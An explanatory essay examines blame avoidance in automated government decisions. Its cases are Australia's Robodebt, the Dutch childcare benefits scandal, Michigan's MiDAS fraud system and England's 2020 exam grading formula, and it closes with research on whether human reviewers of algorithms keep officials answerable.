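For years, the department had compared tax and benefit records, and its officers had checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. Robodebt left most of this checking to the recipient. The department planned to apply it to 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, according to the overview by the royal commission that investigated the scheme, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). The predicted savings depended on handling cases online with few staff. The government expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from Robodebt.

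Ministers also wanted to look tough on fraud. Scott Morrison, the new minister for social services, said in January 2015 that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, Morrison signed a briefing that noted the department's view that the scheme would need new legislation. Yet the proposal that went to Cabinet's budget committee in March did not mention averaging. It stated that the scheme needed no legislation and would not change how officials assessed income.

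A law allowing averaging would have had to change retroactively the basis on which people had received their benefits. The royal commission thought such a law would certainly have met opposition in Parliament and from the public. Leaving averaging out of the proposal avoided that opposition. This resembles what Weaver calls agenda limitation, except that here officials may have kept the unpopular choice from the politicians.

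Two inquiries disagreed about Morrison's role. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that he had "allowed cabinet to be misled", AAP reported. Kylie Kilgour, the deputy commissioner who led the anti-corruption investigation, concluded in March 2026 that he had relied on his department's advice, as busy ministers must. The scheme was one of 51 proposals in his budget submission, and officials who testified confirmed that he had not told them he wanted to avoid legislation. Kilgour instead found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had deliberately misled Social Services officials by telling them the scheme would not involve averaging. Morrison welcomed the result in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) and said it cleared him of misleading Cabinet.

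Kilgour also treated fear of blame as evidence in Morrison's favour. He reasoned that an experienced minister who suspected a deception would have spoken up, because he would have expected it to come out soon and damage him. This reasoning depends on how soon the minister would have expected anyone to find out. More than four years passed before the government stopped relying on averages alone.

### Cover from a lawyer and an ombudsman

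Officials had early signs that many of the debts would be wrong. In the 2015 trials, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department. The royal commission found that if the full scheme went the same way, 60 per cent of cases would produce debts that were probably inaccurate (Self Employed Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). The department did not properly evaluate the trials before launching the full online system in September 2016. It was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year. It left its compliance section's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

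That summer, journalists reported on demonstrably wrong debts and on a young man's suicide. Ministers and officials insisted that the method had not changed and that they were recovering taxpayers' money from people not entitled to it. They did not blame the software. The human services minister, Alan Tudge, used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Holmes called this "an abuse of that power", in a passage that Bill Shorten, a later minister, read out at a press conference (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*).

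Officials most clearly sought cover through legal advice. In early 2017 an in-house lawyer at Social Services advised that they could use averaged income "as a last resort" when a recipient gave no information. The advice cited no statute or court case. Holmes wrote that the department had "obtained cover", and found that pressure on the lawyer had influenced the advice.

The department gave this advice to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, but held back the 2014 warning. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the warning but falsely said the scheme had since changed. Kilgour found that one of them, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers then cited that report against their critics.

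This is much stronger evidence of blame avoidance than anything from 2015. But the officials looked to a legal opinion and a watchdog's report for protection, not to the formula. They needed protection because the formula was unlawful.

Officials also left unwelcome advice unfinished. The consultancy PwC prepared a critical report that Human Services paid for but never received. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that officials could not use averages to determine a person's entitlement. Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it. Members of the appeals tribunal set aside some debts for the same reason, but the tribunal did not publish these decisions, so the department could correct the individual case and carry on with the scheme. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes Holmes's criticism of the legal teams at both departments.

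An official can more easily deny knowing about a problem if the report on it never arrived. However, Kilgour did not find that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services at the time of the PwC report, had acted corruptly.

Lawsuits by two recipients finally forced the government to reconsider its use of income averages. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that an average could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income. In November the government stopped raising debts based solely on averages.

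### Who paid for Robodebt

The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion in debts. After several extensions, the scheme was supposed to save A$4.7 billion, but it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, according to InQld (2023).

The first settlement of a class action paid recipients about A$112 million in 2022. Their lawyers appealed in 2024, after the royal commission uncovered new evidence, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that about 125,000 registered claimants would share this money, which averages A$3,800 each. It put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

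The claimants' lawyers expected to start making payments before the end of 2026 (Department of Social Services, *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*). By August, the company that funded the class action had gone to an appeals court over the payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026). In September, Parliament passed a bill to stop the payments from reducing people's benefits (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

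Few officials faced serious consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and Kilgour began a new investigation in April 2025. After hearing 39 witnesses in private, Kilgour found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. Withnell and Wilson had retired. Kilgour did not refer them to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made to the investigation.

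Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek announced in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* that every investigation following the royal commission was complete. The government then released the sealed chapter that named the six, according to Canberra Daily. The Australian Public Service Commission had found in a separate 2024 inquiry that 12 current and former officials breached their code of conduct. Campbell resigned in 2023 from a later job in the defence department, but no minister resigned over the scheme.

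Felicity de Somerville, whose bank account the government emptied of A$11,500 in 2017, called the decision not to seek charges "grossly disappointing" (Michael West Media, *‘Grossly disappointing’*, 2026). Officials eventually gave an account of Robodebt, by Bovens's definition, and several bodies passed judgement on it, but this took years and taxpayers bore nearly all of the cost.

### The Dutch risk model

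Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and later reclaims any overpayment. In 2013 the authority began using a model to score new claims for the risk of error, and its staff checked the claims with the highest scores. The model had learned from earlier claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect.

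One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, so two parents with otherwise identical claims could receive different scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* added that officials received no explanation of why a claim had scored highly.

The model helped select whom to check, but people decided how much a family had to repay, using a strict reading of the law. Suppose a family's childcare cost €10,000 a year, with the benefit covering €8,000 and the parents owing the other €2,000. If the parents could prove that they had paid only €1,500, the tax authority could reclaim the whole €8,000. If it had instead recalculated the benefit on the €9,500 of costs they could prove, it would have reclaimed only €400.

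Officials said the law required this, and for years the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, agreed. In October 2019 the court changed its interpretation and allowed smaller repayments under the same law. The law had therefore left more room for leniency than officials claimed, though they could fairly cite the court's earlier rulings in their defence.

Many families got into trouble without the model being involved. Investigators also targeted whole childcare agencies they suspected of fraud, and in one case stopped benefits for about 300 families who used the same agency. The tax authority classed many parents as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence, often on little evidence, and then refused them an affordable payment plan.

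Political pressure over fraud helps explain this harshness. In 2013 Dutch television reported that criminals had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits and then taken most of the money. The junior finance minister, Frans Weekers, survived a vote of no confidence, and many members of Parliament demanded tougher checks. The tax authority's anti-fraud work also had to bring in enough money to cover its own cost.

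### A government resigns

Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at the tax authority, wrote in a 2017 memo that the authority had treated the parents at the targeted agency wrongly and should compensate them. Senior officials did not follow her advice. The national ombudsman criticised the same case that year, and parents' lawyers, journalists and two members of Parliament kept asking about it.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published a report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, which criticised ministers, officials, judges and Parliament itself. At the committee's hearings, former ministers tended to say that they had not received the important information or that another ministry was responsible. They made little mention of the risk model in their defence. Officials had earlier blamed the strictness of the law and the parents, whose missing paperwork they treated as a sign of fraud.

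Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. Menno Snel, the junior minister in charge of benefits, had already stepped down in December 2019. Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party. But Rutte's party won the election two months later, and he remained prime minister until 2024. By resigning together, the ministers accepted blame as a group without settling how much each deserved, which is close to the strategy Weaver calls circling the wagons.

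Redress has been slow. By 2026 the government had finished nearly all its assessments of individual parents, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), a letter to Parliament. The government is still working out additional compensation for parents who lost more than the standard payment covered. Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is now the junior minister in charge of redress.

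The Dutch government wants to offer additional compensation to every parent entitled to it by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September that the foundation handling most of these cases was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675. At that rate, it would complete 4,500 cases in the remaining 15 months instead of the required 10,000 or so. Four in five parents choose the foundation, where they can tell their story, although the ministry's online service is about three times as fast. Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) reports that in October the government proposed clearer steps and deadlines for the help parents get from local councils, and equal terms for parents living abroad.

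Some of the damage is hard to compensate. Child protection authorities took more than 2,000 children of affected parents into care, although researchers have not established how often the benefit debts were the cause. A government letter, 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), describes how these families suffered one state intervention on top of another. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that the government had promised to review the files of all these removals but is not going ahead for now. One affected couple, Gerda and Jürgen Deceuninck, had only recently got their daughters, aged 12 and 13, back from a foster family.

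The Dutch government has also compensated people it did not harm. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) cites sources of the newspaper NRC who say that at least 20,000 parents wrongly received €30,000 or more each. The ministry will not reclaim the money, which totals at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about the payments, and the payments delayed help for the real victims.

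Fear of blame may have contributed to this mistake too. After the scandal, turning away a real victim would have brought a minister far more criticism than paying someone who had lost nothing. But the government had also promised to pay quickly, which left less time to check claims.

### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system cost about $47 million and replaced software that was some 30 years old. The agency also cut several hundred jobs. Like Robodebt, MiDAS applied fixed rules, but it accused people of fraud as well as saying they owed money:

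1. It compared what people had reported when claiming benefits with wage records from their employers.
2. If the two seemed to conflict, it sent the person multiple-choice questions, including whether they had intentionally given false information. It often sent these to an online account that the person no longer used.
3. If the person did not reply within about ten days, or gave an answer that the rules treated as suspicious, it recorded a finding of fraud.
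4. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. It could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Some of the conflicts came from the same error as in Robodebt. Employers reported wages every three months, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over the 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $1,950 a week for four weeks, lost her job and then claimed the state's maximum benefit of $362 a week for the other nine. MiDAS would treat her $7,800 in wages as $600 a week, too much to qualify for any benefit. The agency would demand back the $3,258 she had received and add a penalty of $13,032, so she would owe $16,290 even though she had claimed honestly.

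The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found that 93 per cent were wrong. A larger review in 2017 found that 85 per cent of about 40,000 automatic findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of about 22,600 findings in which an employee had played some part. Employee involvement seems to have reduced errors, though employees may have handled different kinds of cases. These figures cover only findings of fraud, and some of the people wrongly accused may still have been overpaid by mistake.

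MiDAS falsely accused tens of thousands of people (Overlap Podcast, 2026). One was Carmelita Colvin, from whom the agency demanded more than $13,000 in 2014. It took money from her wages and tax refunds. Others filed for bankruptcy or had trouble finding work with a fraud finding on their record.

Lawyers for unemployed people recognised the problem early. Steve Gray, who ran a legal clinic at the University of Michigan, complained to the federal labour department in 2015. That August, the state unemployment agency stopped using MiDAS to make fraud findings without an employee's involvement. The state moved the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, to another post in early 2017, and two years later a new governor's administration put Gray in charge of the agency.

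Michigan refunded about $21 million, and one of several lawsuits ended in a further $20 million settlement. The agency had blamed claimants by treating their silence as evidence of fraud. When the lawsuits came, the companies that supplied the software said they had built what the agency ordered.

### What the documents show about motive

In all three cases, savings and pressure over fraud explain the decision to adopt the system better than a wish to avoid blame does:

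| Case | Evidence of savings or fraud pressure | Evidence of blame avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Budget forecasts in the billions, and a minister's promise to police welfare | Disputed for 2015, strong from 2017 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Demands for tougher checks in 2013, and anti-fraud work that had to pay for itself | Politicians feared looking soft on fraud, and officials did not act on the 2017 memo |
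| MiDAS | Staff cuts and large penalties | Little on public record |

The evidence on Robodebt is the most complete. Holmes and Kilgour could compel officials to hand over documents and testify, yet neither appears to have found a document from before the launch in which someone hoped that blame would fall on the formula. Because the search was so thorough, the absence of such a document is more informative than usual.

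Kilgour's explanation of Withnell's conduct is also more ordinary. Staff in Withnell's branch knew little about social security law and did not properly involve the department's lawyers, and a senior manager pressed them to meet an unrealistic timetable. Kilgour quoted the view of Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved the first class-action settlement in 2021, that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. That view is probably fair to most of the people involved, but too generous to Withnell and Wilson, who misled others on purpose.

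The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy*, an opinion article from November 2026, gives Robodebt as an example of officials abandoning responsibility "in favour of supposedly objective and impartial processes". The article is right that automation made the scheme possible, because no department could have paid enough officers to check that many files. But ministers repeatedly said that nothing had changed. If they had wanted to blame an objective machine, they would have had reason to emphasise that it was new.

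Blame avoidance explains why Robodebt continued better than it explains why the scheme began. By early 2017 officials had evidence that many debts were wrong, and stopping would have meant admitting that the government had taken money unlawfully. Each further month of debts made that admission more damaging. Stopping would also have ended the savings that ministers had announced, so officials had both blame and savings as reasons to continue.

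The Dutch case involves a different kind of blame avoidance, in which politicians imposed strict checks and large repayments because they feared criticism for letting fraudsters keep public money. Being tough on fraud was popular in 2013, so they did not need to shift blame to a machine. When it became unpopular, the law and the courts gave them a better defence than a machine would have.

Even if nobody chose automation to avoid blame, it removed people who might have objected. Before Robodebt, an officer who phoned an employer could discover that a person had worked for only half the year. A staff member told a journalist in January 2017 that officers could not check the new system's results against evidence people had already provided. Tudge had a response ready within 15 minutes of learning of the allegations, but it did not address the incorrect debts.

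### Aged care and disability support in 2026

Australians now argue about whether the government is repeating Robodebt in its aged care assessments. Both systems are simple formulas, and in both the government limited what staff could do about a bad result. But Robodebt's income averaging contradicted the law, whereas the home care rules make the tool's result binding. An applicant who shows that the result is unsuitable may therefore still have no legal ground for getting a different one.

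Errors in care assessments are also harder to prove than errors in Robodebt. Someone with a Robodebt could use payslips to show that they had earned nothing in a particular fortnight, but no document records how many hours of help a frail man needs to wash and dress. His family can only argue that the tool weighted his answers badly.

A similar dispute concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for more than 700,000 people with disabilities. In 2021 the government dropped a plan for standardised assessments, which critics had called "robo-planning", after disabled people and state ministers opposed it. The agency that runs the scheme later decided to base new budgets on a different assessment, a structured interview about a person's support needs. Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 that a computer would generate these budgets and that staff would have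 little power to change them. The appeals tribunal would lose its power to set a different budget and could only send the person back for another assessment.

The government has openly tried to slow the growth of spending on disability support, and the minister for aged care has defended the home-care tool partly on cost grounds. These are motives to save money, as with Robodebt, and no released document shows that ministers wanted to shift blame onto the tools. But both arrangements would still give ministers some protection, because a minister can set the total budget and let a formula determine who goes without.

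## The 2020 exam grades in England

In the summer of 2020, a formula decided which students in England would get lower grades than their teachers expected, and A-level students all found out on the same morning. The government had closed schools in March because of Covid-19 and cancelled that summer's A-levels, which decide university places, and GCSEs, which students take at 16. More than a million students who were due to sit these exams still needed grades for jobs or further study, so someone had to estimate them.

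### What the minister asked for

Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, reports to Parliament rather than to the education secretary. On 16 March it sent the Department for Education a paper with 11 options. Its chair, Roger Taylor, later told MPs that Ofqual's first choice had been to hold exams with social distancing, its second to delay them, and its third to use calculated grades (Education Committee, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services*, 2020). In the House of Commons' *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020), an MP quoted Ofqual as having warned that adjusting teachers' estimates in a way that was fair to everyone would be "challenging, if not impossible".

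Two days later the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled the exams. Taylor said Williamson did this without consulting Ofqual further. Williamson disputed this in the Education Committee's *Accountability hearings* (2020), saying that the two sides met on 17 March and that Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, had agreed by the next day that exams were not viable.

In his 31 March *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, Williamson (2020) directed Ofqual to base grades on teachers' judgements but to standardise them across schools. The spread of grades was to match previous years as far as possible. Students could appeal if the process had used the wrong data, but they could not challenge a teacher's judgement of their ability. The law required Ofqual to consider this direction but not to obey it, and Ofqual (2020) replied that it would have "due regard"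 to it. In effect, the minister set roughly how many high grades there would be and left Ofqual to decide how to distribute them.

### How the formula worked

For each subject, teachers gave every student a grade and ranked the students from best to worst. Ofqual trusted the rankings more than the grades, because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting exact results. About a third of their predictions are too high, half are right and a sixth are too low.

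The method was a statistical formula, not a trained model. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how it produced A-level grades:

1. It took the school's results in the subject over the previous three years.
2. It adjusted them if this year's class had better or worse GCSE results than earlier classes.
3. It gave out the resulting grades in the teachers' rank order.
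4. It moved the grade boundaries nationally to bring overall results close to a national prediction.

The first two steps use the equation *P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*), which does not include the teachers' grades. *P* is the share of the class predicted to get a particular grade or better, and *c* is the share of earlier classes who did. Based on national patterns, *q* is the share expected from the GCSE results of this year's class, and *p* is the share expected from those of the earlier classes. *r* is the proportion of students who have a GCSE record, so the adjustment is smaller when many have none.

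Suppose a class of 20 takes an A-level at a school where none of the last 60 students in the subject got an A. This year's class did slightly better at GCSE, and the teacher expects an A for the best student:

| Grade | Past students with this grade or better | Prediction for this class | Ranks the teacher put at this grade | Ranks the formula put at this grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 2% | 1 | None |
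| B | 10% | 15% | 2–5 | 1–3 |
| C | 40% | 45% | 6–12 | 4–9 |
| D | 70% | 75% | 13–16 | 10–15 |
| E | 90% | 95% | 17–20 | 16–19 |
| Fail | 100% | 100% | None | 20 |

Two per cent of 20 students is 0.4, which rounds down to zero, so the best student gets a B. She would still have got a B if the teacher had given her an A*, the top grade, or had given the whole class As. Her own GCSE results help her only by raising the average for the class of 20. The formula lowers eight of the 20 grades, and the student ranked last fails because students at the school have failed before. The national adjustment in the fourth step, which the example leaves out, could still change the grade of a student close to a boundary.

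Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past results are a poor guide to the next ones. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of students entered this year and the total entered in past years, an average that stays low if either number is low. Below 5, students received their teachers' grades. Above 15, the formula did not use those grades, and in between it blended the two. The class of 20 with 60 predecessors has a harmonic mean of 30. A class of 6 with 18 predecessors has one of 9, so the teachers' grades would count for 60 per cent of its predicted results.

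Ofqual tested the formula on 2019 results. When small classes were excluded, it came within one grade of the real result for more than 90 per cent of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But a student can lose a university place over a single grade, and Ofqual assumed in these tests that teachers had ranked students correctly.

### Who lost and who gained

The formula lowered 39.1 per cent of teachers' A-level grades, or about 281,000, and raised 2.2 per cent. Nearly all changes were by one grade. Ofqual had a reasonable case for some adjustment, because the teachers' grades would have increased the share of A and A* grades from about 25 per cent in 2019 to 38 per cent. The formula kept it to just under 28 per cent.

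The share of A and A* grades rose most at private schools, by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2.0 points at comprehensive schools and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Small classes probably explain much of this difference. In Latin, 72 per cent of schools had so few students that their teachers' grades were left unchanged, while in mathematics only 9 per cent did. Ofqual expected the exception for small classes to push grades up. It decided not to offset this by lowering grades further in larger classes, which would have prevented the national rise but hurt students in those classes.

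Taylor argued that the formula was better for poorer students and still reduced the advantage that private schools would have had under teachers' grades. The committee's chair, Robert Halfon, put to him the department's own figures, which were hard to reconcile with the claim about poorer students. The formula cut the share of grades at C or above by 10.42 percentage points for students from poorer backgrounds and by 8.34 for those from better-off ones, leaving the gap between them about two points wider than under teachers' grades. Ofqual replied that final results for different social groups had changed no more than in a normal year. The figures and Ofqual's reply could both be correct if schools with poorer students had graded more optimistically.

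Ofqual also knew the formula would treat some strong students at weak schools unfairly. An MP put the number at about 0.2 per cent of young people. Taylor said identifying them needed human judgement, so Ofqual planned to leave these cases to appeals. It was also considering having exam boards contact the students whose appeals were likely to succeed.

### The reversal

After Scotland abandoned similar grades, Williamson announced on 12 August, the day before A-level results came out in England, that students could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual had advised him that it could not be sure of awarding valid grades this way. It published rules for these appeals on the afternoon of Saturday 15 August, after Williamson's office had approved them. According to Taylor, Williamson phoned that evening to ask the board to reconsider, and the board met at about ten o'clock. Ofqual took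 the rules off its website. Williamson told MPs that he had asked only for a more generous policy, not for the rules to be removed.

Taylor said the board now expected appeals to give 85 or 90 per cent of candidates their teachers' grades anyway, but too slowly for some to keep their university places. On Sunday evening Ofqual decided to use teachers' grades for everyone, and the government announced this on Monday. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Stacey (2020) later told the minister in *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP* that the final share of A and A* grades was 13 percentage points higher than in 2019.

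### Who took the blame

Williamson's description of the system changed as it failed. On results day he wrote in the Department for Education's *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier 13 August* that exam boards had standardised the grades "in line with my Direction". On 1 September he told the Commons that "Ofqual had put in place a system" that people believed to be fair.

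Collier resigned on 25 August. Williamson denied forcing her out, according to The London Economic. The next day the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told students at a school in Leicestershire that their grades "were almost derailed by a mutant algorithm", according to Tes' *PM blames grading crisis on ‘mutant algorithm’* (2020). The department also announced that its top civil servant, Jonathan Slater, would leave because Johnson saw a "need for fresh official leadership", as The Canary quoted it. Williamson kept his post until September 2021.

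Taylor wrote to MPs that the formula had failed to win public confidence even when "operating exactly as we had intended it to", as Civil Service World's *A-Level row* reported. His account contradicts the word "mutant", which suggests a malfunction. The formula kept grades close to those of earlier years because the minister had asked for that, and it relied on schools' past results because Ofqual chose that design. Taylor accepted that the design was Ofqual's decision.

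MPs asked Williamson several times whether Ofqual or his own officials had got it wrong, but he did not answer directly. He told the committee that Ofqual was technically "more answerable to you than they are to me". This was legally correct but left out his direction of 31 March. He had also insisted that he learned of the problems only after results day. In *Ofqual and the exams fiasco*, Camden thought Ofqual's evidence about its meetings with ministers made this hard to believe. The committee had also warned in July that the method could be unfair to some schools.

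Accountability came faster than it did over Robodebt. Within five weeks of results day, MPs had questioned both the regulator and the minister in public and could compare their accounts. But officials suffered most of the consequences. Estelle Morris had resigned as education secretary in 2002 even though there was an exam regulator then too. Having a regulator may have helped Williamson keep his job in 2020, although Johnson could have had other reasons for keeping him.

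The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) reviewed the grading models in all four parts of the United Kingdom and found that all of them had lost public confidence. The Office thought the teams had acted with integrity but had done little to check individual results before releasing them. It did not judge the regulators' performance. It recommended clear roles for the person who commissions a model, typically a minister, and the officials who build it. Clearer roles would have made it harder for Williamson to say in August that the system followed his direction and in September that it was Ofqual's.

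### Why the formula gave so little protection

An independent regulator and a formula separated Williamson from the grades, but the public turned against the policy within days. The losses were unusually easy to see because students could ask their school what grade the teacher had submitted and compare it with the one they received. Hundreds of thousands of lower grades also arrived on one morning, when universities were deciding whom to admit. By contrast, people in the Robodebt scheme received their letters at different times and often had to work out alone what had gone wrong.

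Visibility cannot be the whole explanation, though. In a normal year, roughly a third of teachers' predictions also prove too high and students learn their results together, but few blame the education secretary. Taylor gave the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80 per cent chance of an A. In an exam year, about 200 of them have a bad day and get a B, which they can put down to their own performance. In 2020, the formula had to give Bs to about 200 students who had never been able to sit the exam, so they had good reason to blame whoever had chosen the method.

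The International Baccalaureate, a diploma taught in many countries, provides a rough comparison. The private foundation that runs it also cancelled its 2020 exams. It calculated grades from coursework, teachers' predictions and schools' past results, and published them in early July. Many students complained that their grades were far below their predictions, and thousands signed a petition. Norway's data protection authority said it intended to order the foundation to correct the grades. The foundation raised some grades on 17 August, the same day as England's reversal, and lowered none.

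Students could see these losses just as clearly and all at once, but the foundation held out for about six weeks and the British government for only four days. The foundation's students lived in many different countries and had no minister in common to blame, whereas students in England did, and his party's MPs were hearing from angry parents in their constituencies. Visible losses therefore seem to undo blame-shifting fastest when the people who lose can put pressure on the same politician. The comparison is only suggestive, because England's reversal may have influenced the foundation's.

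Nothing in the published record suggests that Williamson chose a formula to escape blame. Accepting the teachers' grades would have been politically safer, because it would have pleased most families and left later students to deal with the inflated results. He took that course in 2021, when the pandemic stopped exams again, and promised to put "our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". HEPI's *The school grading drama unfolds in five acts* described this as "passing the buck to teachers", who now had to decide each grade and face any disappointed parents. The change also removed a method that had just failed, so avoiding blame may not have been the main reason for it. But this move from a formula to teachers is a more plausible case of anticipatory blame avoidance than the adoption of the formula.

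## Whether a human reviewer keeps someone answerable

When England went back to teachers' grades in 2021, every grade again came from a person who could explain it. Many governments want the same benefit without giving up the software, so they require an official to check its recommendations. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes this check as the default safeguard in American policy, from a White House framework to new state laws.

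### What a reviewer can add

A human reviewer can notice facts that a system has no way to record, as Australian officers could before Robodebt by phoning employers.

Reviewers can also catch a machine's plain mistakes. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 British policymakers, public servants and charity-sector professionals between June and August 2025. One described a social worker who asked Microsoft Copilot to summarise an assessment, then read the summary and found it described "something completely different". The interviewee said that if she had not read it, the person being assessed might not have received the right care plan.

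A named reviewer also gives a tribunal or a member of parliament someone to question and hold to account.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers also improve decisions. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong much less often when an employee had played some part in them, but nearly half of those were still wrong.

### Undue trust in the machine

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's output. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow the output even though other evidence shows it is wrong.

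In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, those students missed it about 41 per cent of the time, while students without an aid missed about 3 per cent of the same events. In medicine, a 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues estimated that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent.

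Dull work makes the problem worse. Faas, Uth and colleagues note in *Don't blame me* (2026) that people who oversee AI systems often struggle to stay focused, so developers give them more software that alerts them or recommends what to do. Reviewers may trust that software too much as well.

Training might help an official who trusts a machine too much, but one who follows it to avoid blame may already suspect that it is wrong. That official needs to know that they won't be punished for overriding it.

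### Whether officials defer

Experiments set in government offices provide less evidence of automation bias than those set in cockpits. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers using a prediction that contradicted other evidence about a teacher's performance. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

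| Participants | Did they defer more to the algorithm than to the expert? | Did they follow advice more when it matched an ethnic stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | No | Not tested |
| 904 citizens | No | Yes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The 904 citizens were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call "selective adherence". The civil servants may have avoided this because they took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which had made Dutch officials more aware of discrimination. If so, selective adherence could return as memory of the scandal fades.

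In these experiments, people trusted an algorithm no more than a human expert, but the comparison can't show whether they deferred too much to both. Participants also had no backlog or manager, and nobody would blame them for a bad choice.

Studies of working officials have found similar results. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), an experiment with Dutch police officers, found that they trusted an AI's recommendations more when these agreed with their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Snow interviewed front-line officials for *From satisficing to artificing* and found that most combined the tool with their own judgement, while some ignored it and few simply deferred to it.

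Selective trust is a problem for supporters of human review. Reviewers who question the machine only when its output surprises them will miss errors that match their own prejudices, whereas reviewers who defer to every output at least treat applicants alike. A model trained on past decisions by similar officials may well reproduce the same prejudices.

### Green's case against review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argued that the policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In the research he reviewed, people were poor at judging how accurate an algorithm was and at choosing when to override it.

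A reviewer who catches most of a system's mistakes can still cancel out the benefit by overturning correct recommendations. In a hypothetical case, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of those but also overturns 38 of the 950 correct ones, so the department ends up with 58 wrong decisions instead of 50.

Green's second argument, a political one, is that a promise of human review makes a faulty system easier to adopt, because critics hear that an official will catch its errors. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for example, allowed judges to keep using the COMPAS score partly because they could disregard it. When the system fails, blame falls on the front-line worker who did not catch the error, and the people who bought or built the system can say they never meant anyone to rely on it alone. Green cites the wrongful arrest in Detroit, which the police chief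 blamed on sloppy detective work.

Lyu and colleagues heard a similar complaint in interviews about support for children with special educational needs. Interviewees described a "liability mismatch" between the people formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the authority or ability to act. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common this is. The interviews also suggest that some council staff use ChatGPT secretly. This weakens oversight because managers cannot organise a review of AI output that nobody has disclosed, as West Midlands Police discovered with Copilot.

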